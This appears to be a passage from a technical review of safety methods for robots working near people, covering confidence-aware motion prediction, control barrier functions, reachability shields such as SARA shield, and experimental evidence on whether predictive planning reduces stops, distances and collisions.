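Every model of a person will sometimes be wrong. Someone may drop a screw and lunge after it, or walk round a puddle that isn't on the robot's map. The three main ways to protect people in these cases differ in how much they assume about the person. Confidence-aware prediction keeps the goal-based forecast but widens it when the person does something surprising. Control barrier functions restrict the robot's movement using a very short forecast from the person's current speed and acceleration. Reachability shields assume little more than a top speed for the person.

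### Widening the forecast after a surprise

In the two-tray example, a movement that favoured the left tray by 0.12 m gave a belief of 77 percent in that tray when β, the rationality parameter, was 10. With β at 1, the odds are e^0.12 ≈ 1.13, which gives 53 percent. The robot learns almost nothing about the goal and also predicts that the hand will wander. This makes it cautious, even when the person behaves predictably and a more precise forecast would have been accurate.

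Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, therefore had the robot estimate β as it watches. They treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person, and not of how rational the person is. Someone who walks round a coffee spill is being sensible, but their path looks irrational to a robot that doesn't know about the spill. After each movement, the software updates its belief about β:

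new belief(β) ∝ P(movement | β) × old belief(β)

Suppose the person's goal is the left tray and the hand can move 10 cm towards it, stay still or move 10 cm away. The formula from goal inference gives these probabilities:

| | Towards the tray | Still | Away from the tray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = 10 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| β = 1 | 37% | 33% | 30% |

If the robot starts undecided between the two values and the hand moves away, the probability it assigns to β = 10 falls from 50 to 23 percent. A second movement away lowers it to 8 percent. The robot then forecasts a 28 percent chance of a third movement away, compared with 20 percent for the first. A robot with β fixed at 10 would still forecast 9 percent.

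The real system considers about ten values of β. Between observations, it shifts its belief back towards equal probabilities for these values, so that older behaviour counts for less. To forecast several steps ahead, it applies the movement probabilities to every position the person might have reached. This produces a map of where they could be at each future moment, which is more spread out when β is low.

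Fisac and colleagues tested this on a small four-rotor drone. A drone never follows its planned path exactly, so they calculated in advance the largest possible tracking error, assuming disturbances such as wind stay within a stated limit. This gives a box around each planned position that should always contain the real drone. The planner adds up the probability that the person will be close enough to collide with a drone anywhere in the box, and rejects the position if the total exceeds 1 percent. This probabilistic safety certificate combines a worst-case bound on the robot's tracking error with a probability for the person's position.

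The 1 percent certificate can understate the risk of a path, because the planner counts only the risk at the path's most dangerous moment. If ten moments each carried a risk of 0.9 percent, the planner would report 0.9 percent, but the true risk could be as high as 9 percent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and argue that constant replanning lets the robot react before the danger arrives. Replanning works only while the robot still has room to escape, and their drone flew at no more than 0.25 m/s in each direction near people who walked at about 1 m/s. Even a true risk of 1 percent would be ten times what the assembly cell could justify to save one second.

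Sixteen people each walked through three set-ups, and the team replayed the 48 recordings beside a simulated drone to compare the adaptive robot with robots whose β stayed at 0.05 or 10.

- When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three robots did about equally well.
- When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance. Both of the others came closer to the person, and they also took longer to reach their destination.
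- When people walked to two known goals and then to an unknown one, the robots kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot finished several seconds sooner.

The safety benefit therefore appeared in only one of the three set-ups, where the robot kept a larger distance from a recording of a person, which couldn't react to it. The team also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

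The method can respond to unexpected movement only after detecting it. Even the lowest β only spreads the probability over movements that the model includes, which here meant standing still or walking at the person's recent speed. Someone who breaks into a run would be outside the forecast region until the software updated its estimate of their speed.

### Limiting speed with a barrier

A control barrier function reduces safety to a single number, h, which is positive while the situation is safe and zero at the limit. The controller may choose only movements that satisfy

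rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h

where γ is a positive setting. Suppose h is the spare distance between the arm and the person in metres, and γ is 2. With one metre to spare, the gap may shrink at up to 2 m/s. With 10 cm to spare it may shrink at 0.2 m/s, and with nothing to spare it may not shrink at all. The controller picks the permitted movement that best matches the planned one, so the arm slows down gradually as the person gets closer. If h starts above zero and the controller can always satisfy the condition, h never becomes negative.

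Parma and colleagues, whose comparison with the classical separation rule appeared earlier, used this idea in June 2026. Their h is the smallest distance they expect between the person and the arm during an emergency stop, minus the required minimum of 0.25 m. The method measures the person's speed and acceleration and assumes the acceleration stays constant until the arm stops, rather than assuming a constant speed of 1.6 m/s.

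Suppose the arm is 0.8 m from the person and approaching at 0.5 m/s. With the team's settings for reaction time and braking, it needs 0.35 seconds and 12.5 cm to stop. The classical rule assumes the person covers 56 cm in that time, which leaves about 12 cm, so the arm is already going too fast. If the person is actually walking at 1 m/s and slowing by 2 m/s every second, they cover only 23 cm, which leaves 45 cm, and the arm may continue. If they are speeding up at the same rate instead, they cover 47 cm, which leaves 20 cm, and the arm has to slow down, even though the person's starting distance and speed are the same.

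The team tested two versions of the controller. One could leave its planned path freely to avoid the person, while the other had to stay close to the path but could also slow down along it. The comparison described earlier used only the first version.

| Controller | Laps completed | Target points reached | Average share of planned speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical separation rule | 41 | 100% | 15% |
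| Barrier, free to leave the path | 994 | 63% | – |
| Barrier, kept near the path | 789 | 93% | 81% |

The version that completed the most laps missed more than a third of its target points and swerved into the person's working area. The version that stayed near its path is more useful, and it still completed 19 times as many laps as the classical rule. On a real UR10e industrial arm, it deviated from the path by 1.1 cm on average, about half as much as the freer version. The team reports no lap counts for the real arm, so the evidence for the productivity gain comes only from simulation. The three performance measures don't include how often the arm came too close to the person.

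A plot from the real arm shows that h was at times negative while the arm was still moving towards the person. The person had approached too quickly for the arm to brake and reverse in time, so the controller could no longer satisfy the condition and the mathematical guarantee no longer applied. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger minimum distance, which would undo some of their gain in speed. Their conclusion that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety" is hard to reconcile with this plot.

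Measuring acceleration is also difficult. As calculated earlier, a camera with position errors of 1 cm can produce acceleration errors of about 15 m/s² without smoothing. Over a stop of 0.35 seconds, that error would shift the person's predicted position by more than 90 cm, and the margin is only 25 cm. Smoothing reduces the error but delays the detection of a sudden lunge. The team added a radar sensor to check the person's position, which would catch some camera failures but wouldn't make the acceleration estimate precise.

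### Keeping a safe stop available

A reachable set contains all the positions a person or robot could occupy within a given time under stated limits on movement. A reachability shield uses these sets to make sure that the robot can always stop before the person gets to it, whatever the person does within the limits. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, put such a shield around a learned policy. The policy chooses where the arm should go next five times a second, and the shield checks the movement 250 times a second:

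1. The software plans an intended trajectory towards the position that the policy has chosen.
2. It takes the next short step of that trajectory and adds a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path.
3. It calculates the space the arm would sweep through during the step and the stop, and the space each part of the person's body could reach in the same time at up to 2 m/s.
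4. If these spaces don't overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do, the arm follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed the check.

Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s towards a hand 50 cm away and needs 0.2 seconds and 5 cm to stop. In that time the hand could move 40 cm, and the sensor might be wrong by 3 cm. These three distances add up to 48 cm, so the shield allows the next step. If the hand were 47 cm away, the arm would brake.

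The proof works by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. The shield allows a step only if a verified stop can follow it, so if the next check fails, the arm already has a safe way to stop. This holds however long the arm runs and whatever actions the policy outputs, including random movements at the start of training.

The researchers tested the shield in simulation with a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. In the first experiment, the arm had to reach random positions. Without the shield, the moving arm hit the person in about 20 percent of attempts, and with the shield it never did. In about 10 percent of attempts with the shield, the recorded person walked into the stationary arm, which the researchers count as a safe collision. The arm reached about 65 percent of its targets both with and without the shield.

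In the second experiment, the person stood in the way of the arm's shortest path. Late in training, the unshielded policy still hit the person in about a quarter of attempts, and it never learned to reach the target. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. A collision ended the attempt, so the shield gave the policy more experience of acting near a person. This is a strong result for safe learning, but it comes from one recorded person in one simulated workplace.

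### Allowing contact that shouldn't injure

A shield that forbids all contact still often stops the arm when a person works close to it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method with SARA shield, which allows the arm to touch someone while moving slowly enough.

How slowly the arm must move depends on whether it could trap the person. Experiments on skin injuries found that a free hand withstands impacts at 5 to 20 times the speed that injures a trapped one. At each check, the shield uses the reachable sets to determine whether trapping is possible. It can rule out trapping if the body part can't reach the bench in time, if the gap between the arm and the bench is wider than the body part, or if every point of the arm is moving away from the bench.

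The shield then compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact. For a hand and a sharp-edged tool, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it couldn't. With an effective mass of 4.3 kg at the gripper, these energies correspond to speeds of about 0.10 and 0.42 m/s. The limit for the face is never above 0.11 joules.

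To measure how much protection slows the arm, the team recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated the arm beside them. The table shows how far the arm moved along its path with a blunt gripper, as a share of the distance it covered with no protection.

| Method | Distance covered | Proof of safety under the team's assumptions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
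| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 7% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% | No |
| Shield that stops before any contact | 59% | Yes |
| Shield that treats every contact as trapping | 82% | Yes |
| Full SARA shield | 93% | Yes |

Most of the improvement over the older shield came from allowing gentle contact. Distinguishing free contact from trapping added about 10 percentage points. The fixed speed of 0.25 m/s is not provably safe, because even a light arm with a sharp tool can injure someone at that speed.

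When a real arm worked beside a person, it traveled 94 percent as far with SARA shield as it did with no shield, compared with 56 percent for the shield that stops the arm before contact. The collision tests used a force-measuring device and a pendulum in place of a person, and no reading exceeded its limit. These tests support the calculation of the arm's energy, but the injury limits for sharp tools are less certain because they rest partly on the assumption that human skin resembles animal dew claws.

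The energy check also covers only the first impact. If the arm traps a hand, something else has to release the pressure. In the tests, a force sensor on the gripper triggered a reaction within a tenth of a second.

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) builds an earlier version of this shield into eight simulated tasks, so that other researchers can train policies without designing their own protection. The shield either stops the arm before contact or, for handovers, slows it to 5 mm per second. The team trained policies on six of the tasks. The policies learned to reach for a position and to pick up and place objects, and had some success at lifting a board with a person and handing over an object. They failed to take an object from a person or to build a stack together, though the shield can keep even a policy that fails at its task from hitting anyone.

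### Assuming that the person will help

The shields above allow for a person who moves straight at the arm at top speed. Drivers could hardly pass one another if they planned for this, so they count on other people to brake. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea. The designer lists backup actions, such as braking at or above a set rate while steering within a set range. The shield assumes that a person who can't otherwise be sure of avoiding an accident will take one of these actions. The shield lets the robot continue only if both the robot and the person could still stop safely.

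The team put this shield around a controller that drove straight for its goal and ignored people. In simulated merges, crossings and left turns, the shielded car never hit a simulated person. The team then tested it with 18 real people, who drove with a keyboard and tried to reach their goal first without compromising safety. Some of these runs ended in collisions. A hand-built planner that extrapolated each person's current velocity was somewhat safer but much slower.

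Inala and colleagues made the shield's settings as aggressive as they could while keeping simulated people safe, and they suggest tuning the settings to real drivers. More cautious settings would probably help, but the guarantee still wouldn't cover anyone who fails to react. In the assembly cell, for example, someone looking the other way won't pull their hand back when the arm approaches, even if the designer assumed they would.

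### What the guarantees rest on

Each guarantee holds only while its assumptions do:

| Assumption | Methods that need it | How it could fail in the assembly cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The forecast gives realistic probabilities | Confidence-aware prediction | The person does something the model leaves out |
| The person's acceleration stays nearly constant during a stop | The 2026 barrier method | The person starts a sudden reach |
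| No body part exceeds a top speed | Reachability shields | The person lunges for a falling part |
| Sensors locate the whole body within a known error and delay | All of them | The arm hides a hand from the camera |
| The robot moves and brakes as its model predicts | All of them | A heavy part or worn brakes lengthen the stop |
| A stopped robot is harmless | Barriers that fall back on braking, and shields | The arm stops with a hand trapped beneath it |

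Even the assumed top speed of a person varies between papers. Thumm and Althoff used 2.0 m/s in 2022, while the SARA shield paper uses 1.6 m/s for every body part. Both cite ISO 13855, which uses 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand. During a 0.3-second stop, the difference amounts to 12 cm, so a shield set to 1.6 m/s could miss a hand moving at the speed given in the standard.

Incomplete sensing is a bigger problem. A shield computes its reachable set from the last measured position of each body part, so it can't compute one for a person it has never detected. The human movements in both papers came from motion-capture systems, which track a body far more reliably than a single camera above a bench. Thumm and colleagues write that SARA shield also works with depth cameras or laser scanners, but only if the designer can bound the error and delay. Expanding the region around a hidden hand, as suggested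 earlier, would preserve the guarantee but often stop the arm.

The assumption that a stopped robot is harmless can fail when the arm is holding something sharp. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg moving at 1.6 m/s carries about 0.77 joules, twice SARA shield's limit for free contact with a sharp edge, so someone could cut themselves on a stationary blade. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the person doesn't actively move into harmful contact.

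### Is a proof about collisions enough?

Researchers who favour formal verification can reply that these assumptions are few and that engineers can check most of them before the robot cell goes into use. They can time how long the arm takes to stop with its heaviest part, measure the sensor's delay and look for blind spots. Nobody can check a learned predictor in the same way, because nobody can list everything a person might do that it would fail to predict. Thumm and Althoff add that making collisions rare is not enough around people. A shield's safety proof also still holds when engineers replace the policy underneath, which matters now that companies release new robot models every few months.

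This is a strong case for preventing collisions, but it doesn't cover misunderstood instructions. Quartey points out that a plan can satisfy its specification even when the specification misrepresents what the person asked for. He asks separately whether the robot understood the person, whether its actions had the intended effect and whether its model still matches the world. A collision shield needs the model's positions to match the world, but it can't detect whether the robot understood the person.

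Suppose the arm is holding up the half-built car while the person tightens a screw underneath. The person says "leave it there", meaning the arm should keep holding the car. The software interprets this as "put the car down", so the gripper opens and the car drops onto the person's hand. The arm itself never touches the person, and the proof remains correct.

The objection shows that the proof covers only some kinds of harm, but the proof is still just as valuable for those. Most misunderstandings at a bench would only waste time, such as when the robot fetches a short tube instead of a long one. If a misunderstanding sends the arm towards someone, the shield still stops it, because the proof doesn't depend on why the arm is moving. Verification researchers could also add a rule that the gripper must not open while a hand is below the load. But someone has to think of that rule first, and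 a latent safety filter would need examples of the failure too.

### Combining a shield with a predictive planner

A shield and a predictive planner can work together because they run at different speeds and do different jobs. The planner uses its model of the person to choose a task and a path a few times a second. The shield checks each short step and can override the planner. If the planner predicts that the person will reach right and sends the arm over the left tray, but the person reaches left, the shield brakes the arm. The wrong prediction then only delays the work by a second or two, as long as the shield's assumptions hold.

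Adding prediction to the shield makes the robot faster. A shield alone can only react, so an arm that keeps taking the short path will keep stopping. A planner that predicts the hand will be above the left tray can take the detour and avoid the stop. With confidence-aware prediction, the planner could also leave more room when β falls, before the shield has to intervene. The policy in Thumm and Althoff's second experiment learned to go round the person without a separate predictive model, so a planner isn't the only way to get this benefit.

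The shield protects the person from a bad forecast only if the forecast can't weaken it. If the planner and the shield rely on the same camera, one missed hand can mislead the planner and disable the shield, so the shield needs sensors that don't share the planner's blind spots. The planner must also be unable to shrink the region that the shield checks, though designers will want to allow this because a smaller region means fewer stops. The conformal regions with separate thresholds, described earlier, shrink the region in this way, and a shield that relied on them would have the same extra misses.

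## Does planning with a model make shared workspaces safer in experiments?

Experiments give fairly good evidence that a robot that predicts what a person will do and plans around it keeps further away and stops less often. The evidence that it hits people less often is much weaker, and none of the experiments below measured injuries.

Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people share a task with two versions of a robot. One planned its movements around where the person was about to work, and the other took the shortest path. With the first version, people finished 5.57 percent faster, the robot spent 17.3 percent less time idle, and the average distance between person and robot was 15.1 percent greater. People also said they felt safer and more comfortable with it.

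Speed and distance improved together, which is encouraging because improving one usually worsens the other. But a 15 percent gain is very little when the distance is small. If the standard robot stayed 20 cm away on average, the gain would be 3 cm, which a hand moving at 2.0 m/s crosses in 0.015 seconds. The shortest-path robot also took no account of the person, so a robot that avoided only the person's current position might have done just as well. The same comparison appears in Lasota's 2014 thesis, *Developing safe and efficient robotic assistants for close-proximity human-robot collaboration*, so the two publications are not independent evidence.

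Distance is also only an indirect measure of safety. The table lists the outcomes an experiment could measure, ordered roughly from the weakest evidence about harm to the strongest.

| Outcome | What it leaves out | Experiments on predictive planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error | What the robot does with the forecast | Many |
| Distance kept | How fast the robot is moving | Several, some with real people |
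| Protective stops | Whether the person was in danger | A few small trials |
| Collisions | How hard the robot hits | Mostly simulated people |
| Contact force | How much the body part can withstand | None of those below |
| Injury | Near misses | None of those below |

### Prediction error

A more accurate forecast doesn't necessarily make a robot behave better around people. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested this with 80 participants in the United States and France. Two people at a time built towers of blocks at six small tables while a mobile robot drove between the tables. Each pair did five trials of about three and a half minutes, and only the robot's way of forecasting people's movements changed:

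- It didn't detect people at all.
- It assumed that they would stand still.
- It assumed that they would keep walking at the same velocity.
- It used a neural network trained on recorded movements.
- It used a planner called CoHAN, which assumes that people and robots share the effort of avoiding each other.

The usual measure of accuracy, the average distance between forecast and actual positions, did not reliably predict how well the robot navigated or what people thought of it. One reason is that forecasts with the same average error can affect the robot differently. If the robot is passing a person on the right, a forecast that puts the person 20 cm too far left would send it too close, but one that puts them 20 cm too far right would not.

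CoHAN did no better than the simpler methods. In the cramped room, when the robot gave way to people, they often did not give way in return. Making the robot more efficient often made people less efficient and less comfortable.

Stratton and colleagues measured productivity, smoothness of movement, discomfort and workload, so their results don't show which robot was least likely to hit someone. But the results do suggest that low forecasting errors on recorded movements, such as PhysMoP's 2.1 millimetres, are poor evidence of safety until someone has tested the forecasts in a moving robot.

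### Distance

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction*, used their forecasts to control a moving robot. An industrial arm fetched computer parts using the software from *SERoCS* while a person nearby made one of four set hand movements. The researchers told the person not to respond to the arm and relied on emergency brakes to keep the trials safe. They ran 80 trials without prediction, in which the arm responded only to the person's current position, and 80 with each of four predictors.

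Two of the predictors were linear formulas and two were neural networks. Only one of each kind adapted to the person during the trial. The efficiency score compares how close the arm stayed to its target with how close it would have stayed with nobody there, so a score of 1 means the person caused no disruption.

| Predictor | Average prediction error | Average distance from the person | Efficiency score |
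| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.26 m | 0.66 |
| Linear, adapting | 0.14 m | 0.56 m | 0.57 |
| Neural network, adapting | 0.12 m | 0.56 m | 0.55 |
| Neural network, fixed | 0.23 m | 0.55 m | 0.40 |
| Linear, fixed | 0.47 m | 0.92 m | 0.35 |

Without prediction, the average distance between human and robot was 0.255 m, below the 0.3 m that Zhao and colleagues considered the minimum for safety. Every predictor at least doubled the average distance. The researchers write that the adapting predictors brought efficiency back to the level without prediction, but efficiency scores with these predictors were still 13 and 17 percent lower. The fixed predictors lowered the scores by 40 and 46 percent.

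The least accurate predictor, whose average error was nearly half a metre, kept the arm furthest from the person. It probably made the arm avoid places where the person wasn't going, and the arm got the least done, so judging these predictors by distance alone would favour the worst one.

Much of the benefit of prediction may also be due to a slow planner. The short-term safety planner updated only once a second, so a hand moving at 2.0 m/s could travel two metres between updates. The reachability shields described earlier check a movement 250 times a second. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a low update rate gives the robot less time to escape. A faster planner without prediction might have achieved some of the same gain.

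Measuring safety by distance can also make a sensible precaution look useless. In *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization*, Jain, Chen and colleagues (2020) replayed recorded reaching movements beside a simulated arm. Their planner, CoMOTO, used the first second of a reach to forecast the rest, then planned a path that balanced distance from the person against other aims, such as staying visible. They compared it with an arm that kept to its original path and one that followed the same path but slowed down near the person.

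| Share of the path more than 20 cm from the person | Original path | Original path, slowing near the person | CoMOTO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person standing still | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Both reaching for distant objects | 75% | 75% | 95% |
| Both reaching for objects close together | 52% | 52% | 62% |

Slowing down left the distances almost unchanged because the arm still followed the same path. But an arm at half speed carries a quarter of the kinetic energy, so slowing down could prevent an injury without improving this measure. Its drawback was that the arm stopped within 6 cm of the person and sometimes couldn't finish. Each row of the table is based on only five recorded movements, and CoMOTO's lead in distance over all the alternatives was not statistically significant.

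A robot that stops for people can end up closer to them on average than one that steers around them. In a pilot study for *SplatCtrl* (2026), eight people stacked cubes beside a real arm that either halted whenever they entered its workspace or steered around them. The arm that halted often stayed still close to the person, which reduced the average distance, and the work took longer. But a stationary arm 20 cm away is usually less dangerous than a moving one at 40 cm. The arm that steered reacted to people without predicting their movements, so keeping further away doesn't always require a predictive model.

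*SM2ITH* (2025) tested a mobile robot with an arm and measured the time it spent within 0.45 m of a person, which is a somewhat more direct measure of danger. Without prediction, the robot stayed near its ideal path but frequently cut across people's routes. When it assumed that people would keep walking at the same velocity, it spent less time close to them but was less efficient. A forecast that took the robot's own plan into account gave a better compromise between proximity and efficiency.

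### Interruptions and protective stops

A robot arm that blocks someone's hands can ruin delicate work without touching them. In *Considering Human Behavior in Motion Planning for Smooth Human-Robot Collaboration*, Zhao and Pan (2018) asked eight people to thread a string through a small component while an arm carried an object past them. If the arm got in the way, the attempt counted as a failure.

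The researchers first recorded each person doing the two versions of the task 20 times, one version with a 5 cm string and the other with a 20 cm string. They used the recordings to build an occupancy map, which divides the workspace into small cubes and counts how often part of the person was in each. A planner then searched for a path through cubes that were rarely occupied. The map is a very simple predictive model, since it assumes only that people will be where they usually are.

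Each person made 60 attempts across three robot paths. The first was short and ignored the person, the second avoided the busy cubes, and the third also kept some distance from them. In simulation, these paths averaged 0.68, 0.76 and 1.11 m. Both paths that used the map raised the success rate. All eight people liked the second path best, and most complained that the third took too long. One person found the third path hard to predict and hesitated, while another found it a useful signal that the arm was moving.

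Chuy, Sapra and colleagues (2023) later ran a similar test of CoMOTO with 18 real people in *Benefits of Multi-Objective Trajectory Adaptation in Close-Proximity Human-Robot Interaction*. They report that participants had significantly fewer interruptions with CoMOTO than with a robot that took the shortest path, although CoMOTO's movements took longer. CoMOTO's paths were shorter than those of a robot that stayed as far away as it could, and a large majority of participants preferred CoMOTO.

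The number of protective stops is a more direct measure of safety than the number of interruptions, because it shows how often the robot has to rely on its brakes. In *Proactive Motion Planning for Human-Robot Cooperation*, Basei, Lamon and colleagues (2026) counted these stops in a five-minute test with ten people, who assembled blocks while an arm picked and placed objects in the same area. They compared a reactive planner, which considered only the person's current position, with a predictive planner that also used a neural network's forecast of the person's motion over the next second.

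| Average result | Reactive | Predictive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed by the robot | 12.7 | 15.5 |
| Stops per task | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Changes of path without stopping, per task | 0.49 | 2.66 |

In Basei and colleagues' experiment, the predictive planner replaced many of the stops with small changes of path. The network had no training data from this cell, which makes the result more useful to small firms that can't record their own. But the researchers advised participants to move as little as possible in front of the robot, and people at a real bench may move more. The researchers did not report distances or collision counts.

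A robot can also avoid stops by changing the order of its tasks. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm put small items into any of four boxes while a person packed and inspected nearby. A safety system slowed the arm in steps as the person got closer. A neural network learned from about 90 minutes of recorded work to predict how much the safety system would slow the arm on its way to each box. The robot then chose the box with the smallest expected slowdown.

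This network doesn't forecast the person's movements, but it needs to know what they are doing, so the person pressed a button at the start of each operation. The average time per item was 18.6 seconds with the network, compared with 24.7 seconds with randomly chosen boxes and 24.5 seconds with a reactive rule that chose the box furthest from the person's current position. The person moved around so much that their current position was almost useless for choosing a job that would take about 14 seconds. This is some of the clearest evidence that prediction can achieve something that detection alone can't, although the benefit was faster work rather than greater safety.

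A robot can learn similar behavior without making forecasts. In *A Task-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Task-Motion Planner for Safe Human-Robot Cooperation*, Liu, de Winter and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by trial and error to pick up blocks away from the busiest part of a table. Over 20 simulated runs, it changed path less often and chose fewer blocked targets than three simpler methods of ordering the work. The person was simulated as a pair of arms moving at random around a central point. They used a real robot only in a demonstration.

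### Collisions

Counting collisions gives a better idea of danger, but researchers can't let a robot repeatedly hit real people. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses animated people. The benchmark, released in November 2026, has 37 simulated tasks in which a person hints at what they want, does part of the job, interrupts it or works on something else nearby. A run fails if the robot collides with the person.

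The benchmark includes two hand-written programs that use the same grasps and the same motion planner. One also receives the person's position, when each of the person's actions starts and ends, and what the robot should do next in response. The program with this information succeeded in 99 percent of runs, compared with 48 percent for the one without it. In one task that involved taking an object safely from the person, the program with the information always succeeded and the other never did.

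This is strong evidence for representing the person, but not necessarily for prediction. The informed program received the true state of the simulation, which no camera could provide. Many of the other program's failures may have come from pursuing the wrong goal rather than hitting anyone.

Of four learned policies, π0, an earlier relative of Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model, completed the most runs (19 percent), but ACT was the safest. ACT collided in 10.2 percent of its runs, the lowest rate of the four, and its closest approach to the person averaged 13.3 cm. It may have been safer partly because it got less done, completing only 10 percent of its runs. These models are older than the best of 2026, so their low scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

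Zhou and colleagues also trained policies on recordings from the benchmark, which improved the policies' performance in simulation. In a test with a real robot on one family of tasks, the training helped when a person did part of the work but not when they interrupted it. This gap matters because an interruption can put a hand where the robot was about to move. The simulated interruptions are also easier than real ones in one respect, because the animated people follow scripts and don't adapt to the robot.

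*HABIT* (2026), a dataset for training robots around people, evaluates safety more strictly. A robot passes the safety test for a step only if it touches neither the person nor anything they are holding. In the assembly cell, a robot that knocked a screwdriver out of someone's hand would fail the test for that step.

Collision counts don't distinguish a brush against a sleeve from a blow to the head. The force measurements for SARA shield do, but they tested a shield, not a predictive planner. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) cites a 5 percent probability of serious injury when a modern lightweight arm hits someone, even at 2 m/s. If that figure applied to every collision in a cell, an arm that hit someone once a month would cause a serious injury about every 20 months. The actual probability would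 depend heavily on the tool and the part of the body.

### Does prediction add anything to a separation monitor?

One possible explanation for many of these results is that prediction, like the shields described earlier, mainly reduces the number of stops and makes people safer only where the monitor is missing or has gaps.

*Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Flowers, Faroni and colleagues, 2023) provides a good test because a monitor limited the arm's speed in every run. Its planner, STAP, uses a map of which points the person will occupy and when. If a hand will be above the left tray for the next two seconds, STAP can make the arm wait, go around the hand, or pass once the hand has gone. It also estimates how much the monitor would slow the arm on each path.

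One study compared STAP with three other planners. One reacted to the person's current position, one bent its path away from the predicted movement, and one avoided every point the person would occupy at any time during the task. The tests covered three tasks on a simulated arm, a second simulated arm and a real one, with ten runs of each. The faster version of STAP took 47 percent less time on average, and 45 percent less with the real arm. The average distance from the person was also greater in every test but one.

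The time saving may be unusually large because the monitor was very strict. Its formula used a braking deceleration of only 0.1 m/s², compared with 2.5 m/s² in the experiment by Parma and colleagues. With a person standing still one metre away, the formula limits the arm to about 0.43 m/s, but at 2.5 m/s² the limit would be about 1.9 m/s. A planner can save less time by avoiding the person when the monitor slows the arm less. STAP had 60 seconds to plan each movement, which restricts it to work that people repeat in much the same way.

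| Experiment | Protection during the tests | What improved with prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and colleagues | Separation monitor | Time; distance in nearly every test |
| Basei and colleagues | Speed limits based on distance, and stops | Stops; tasks completed |
| Faroni and colleagues (2025) | Speed limits based on distance | Time |
| Zhao and colleagues | Safety planner updating once a second; emergency brakes | Distance, but not efficiency |
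| Zhao and Pan | Arm followed a fixed path without reacting | Tasks completed without blocking |

The pattern fits the explanation but supports it less than it appears to, because two of the three experiments with good protection didn't report distances or collisions and so couldn't have shown a safety gain. The third found a greater distance between the person and the robot. Flowers and colleagues interpret this mainly as a gain in comfort, which is reasonable as long as the monitor works. But if the arm hid a hand from the cameras, the extra distance could prevent a collision.

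Fewer stops can also make people slightly safer, because each stop depends on the monitor and brakes working. In the test by Basei and colleagues, the reactive planner stopped about 5.2 times in five minutes, and the predictive one stopped about 3.1 times while completing more tasks. That is roughly 62 and 37 stops an hour. If one stop in 100,000 failed, a made-up rate, a failure would occur about every 1,600 hours with the reactive planner and every 2,700 hours with the predictive one.

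This calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that the planner prevents dangerous and harmless stops equally well. A planner can avoid a hand that moves predictably in full view, but that is also when the monitor works best. If a hand comes out from behind a box, the forecast and the monitor can both fail because the hand was hidden, and prediction would hardly change how often that happens.

A firm could also use the time it saves to make the workspace safer. If prediction lets the arm deliver 22 percent more tubes, the integrator could increase the separation distance until output falls back to its old level, but managers may prefer to keep the higher output.

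### Small trials and changing habits

Several of the most favourable comparisons used a baseline that ignored the person. These were the comparisons by Lasota and Shah, by Zhao and Pan, and with the shortest-path robot in the study by Chuy and colleagues. Such experiments can't separate the benefit of predicting people from the benefit of accounting for them at all. Basei, Faroni, Flowers and their respective colleagues used reactive baselines, which are much fairer.

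The samples are also far too small to detect rare accidents. The predictive planner tested by Basei and colleagues completed about 155 tasks. Even if it touched nobody, that would rule out only collision rates above roughly one in 50 tasks. Flowers and colleagues ran each planner 30 times with a real arm, so the same limit for each is about one in ten runs. A meta-analysis would be difficult because the experiments measure different things. Zhao and colleagues average the distance over a whole trial, Jain and colleagues count how much of the path lies beyond 20 cm, and *SM2ITH* measures time within 45 cm.

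Asking more people how safe they feel wouldn't solve the problem. Lopez and colleagues had 111 participants work with a robot arm run by four versions of one predictive controller. The arm either sped up or slowed down to avoid a hand, and kept either a short or a long distance from it. None of the versions made the work feel significantly more demanding. People rated the arm as more hesitant, fragile and rough when it slowed down, while the distance it kept had little effect on their impressions. Since every version used prediction, the study doesn't show whether prediction helped, but it does show that people can have a better impression of an arm that moves faster near their hands, even though a faster arm hits harder.

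Short sessions don't show what happens once people get used to the robot. Participants in the study by Zhao and Pan learned to work around the arm's path within a few attempts, which helped them. Over months, someone might also learn that the arm always goes around them and stop watching it. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing this when they told people not to respond to the arm, but following that instruction for one trial is different from losing the habit of watching the arm.

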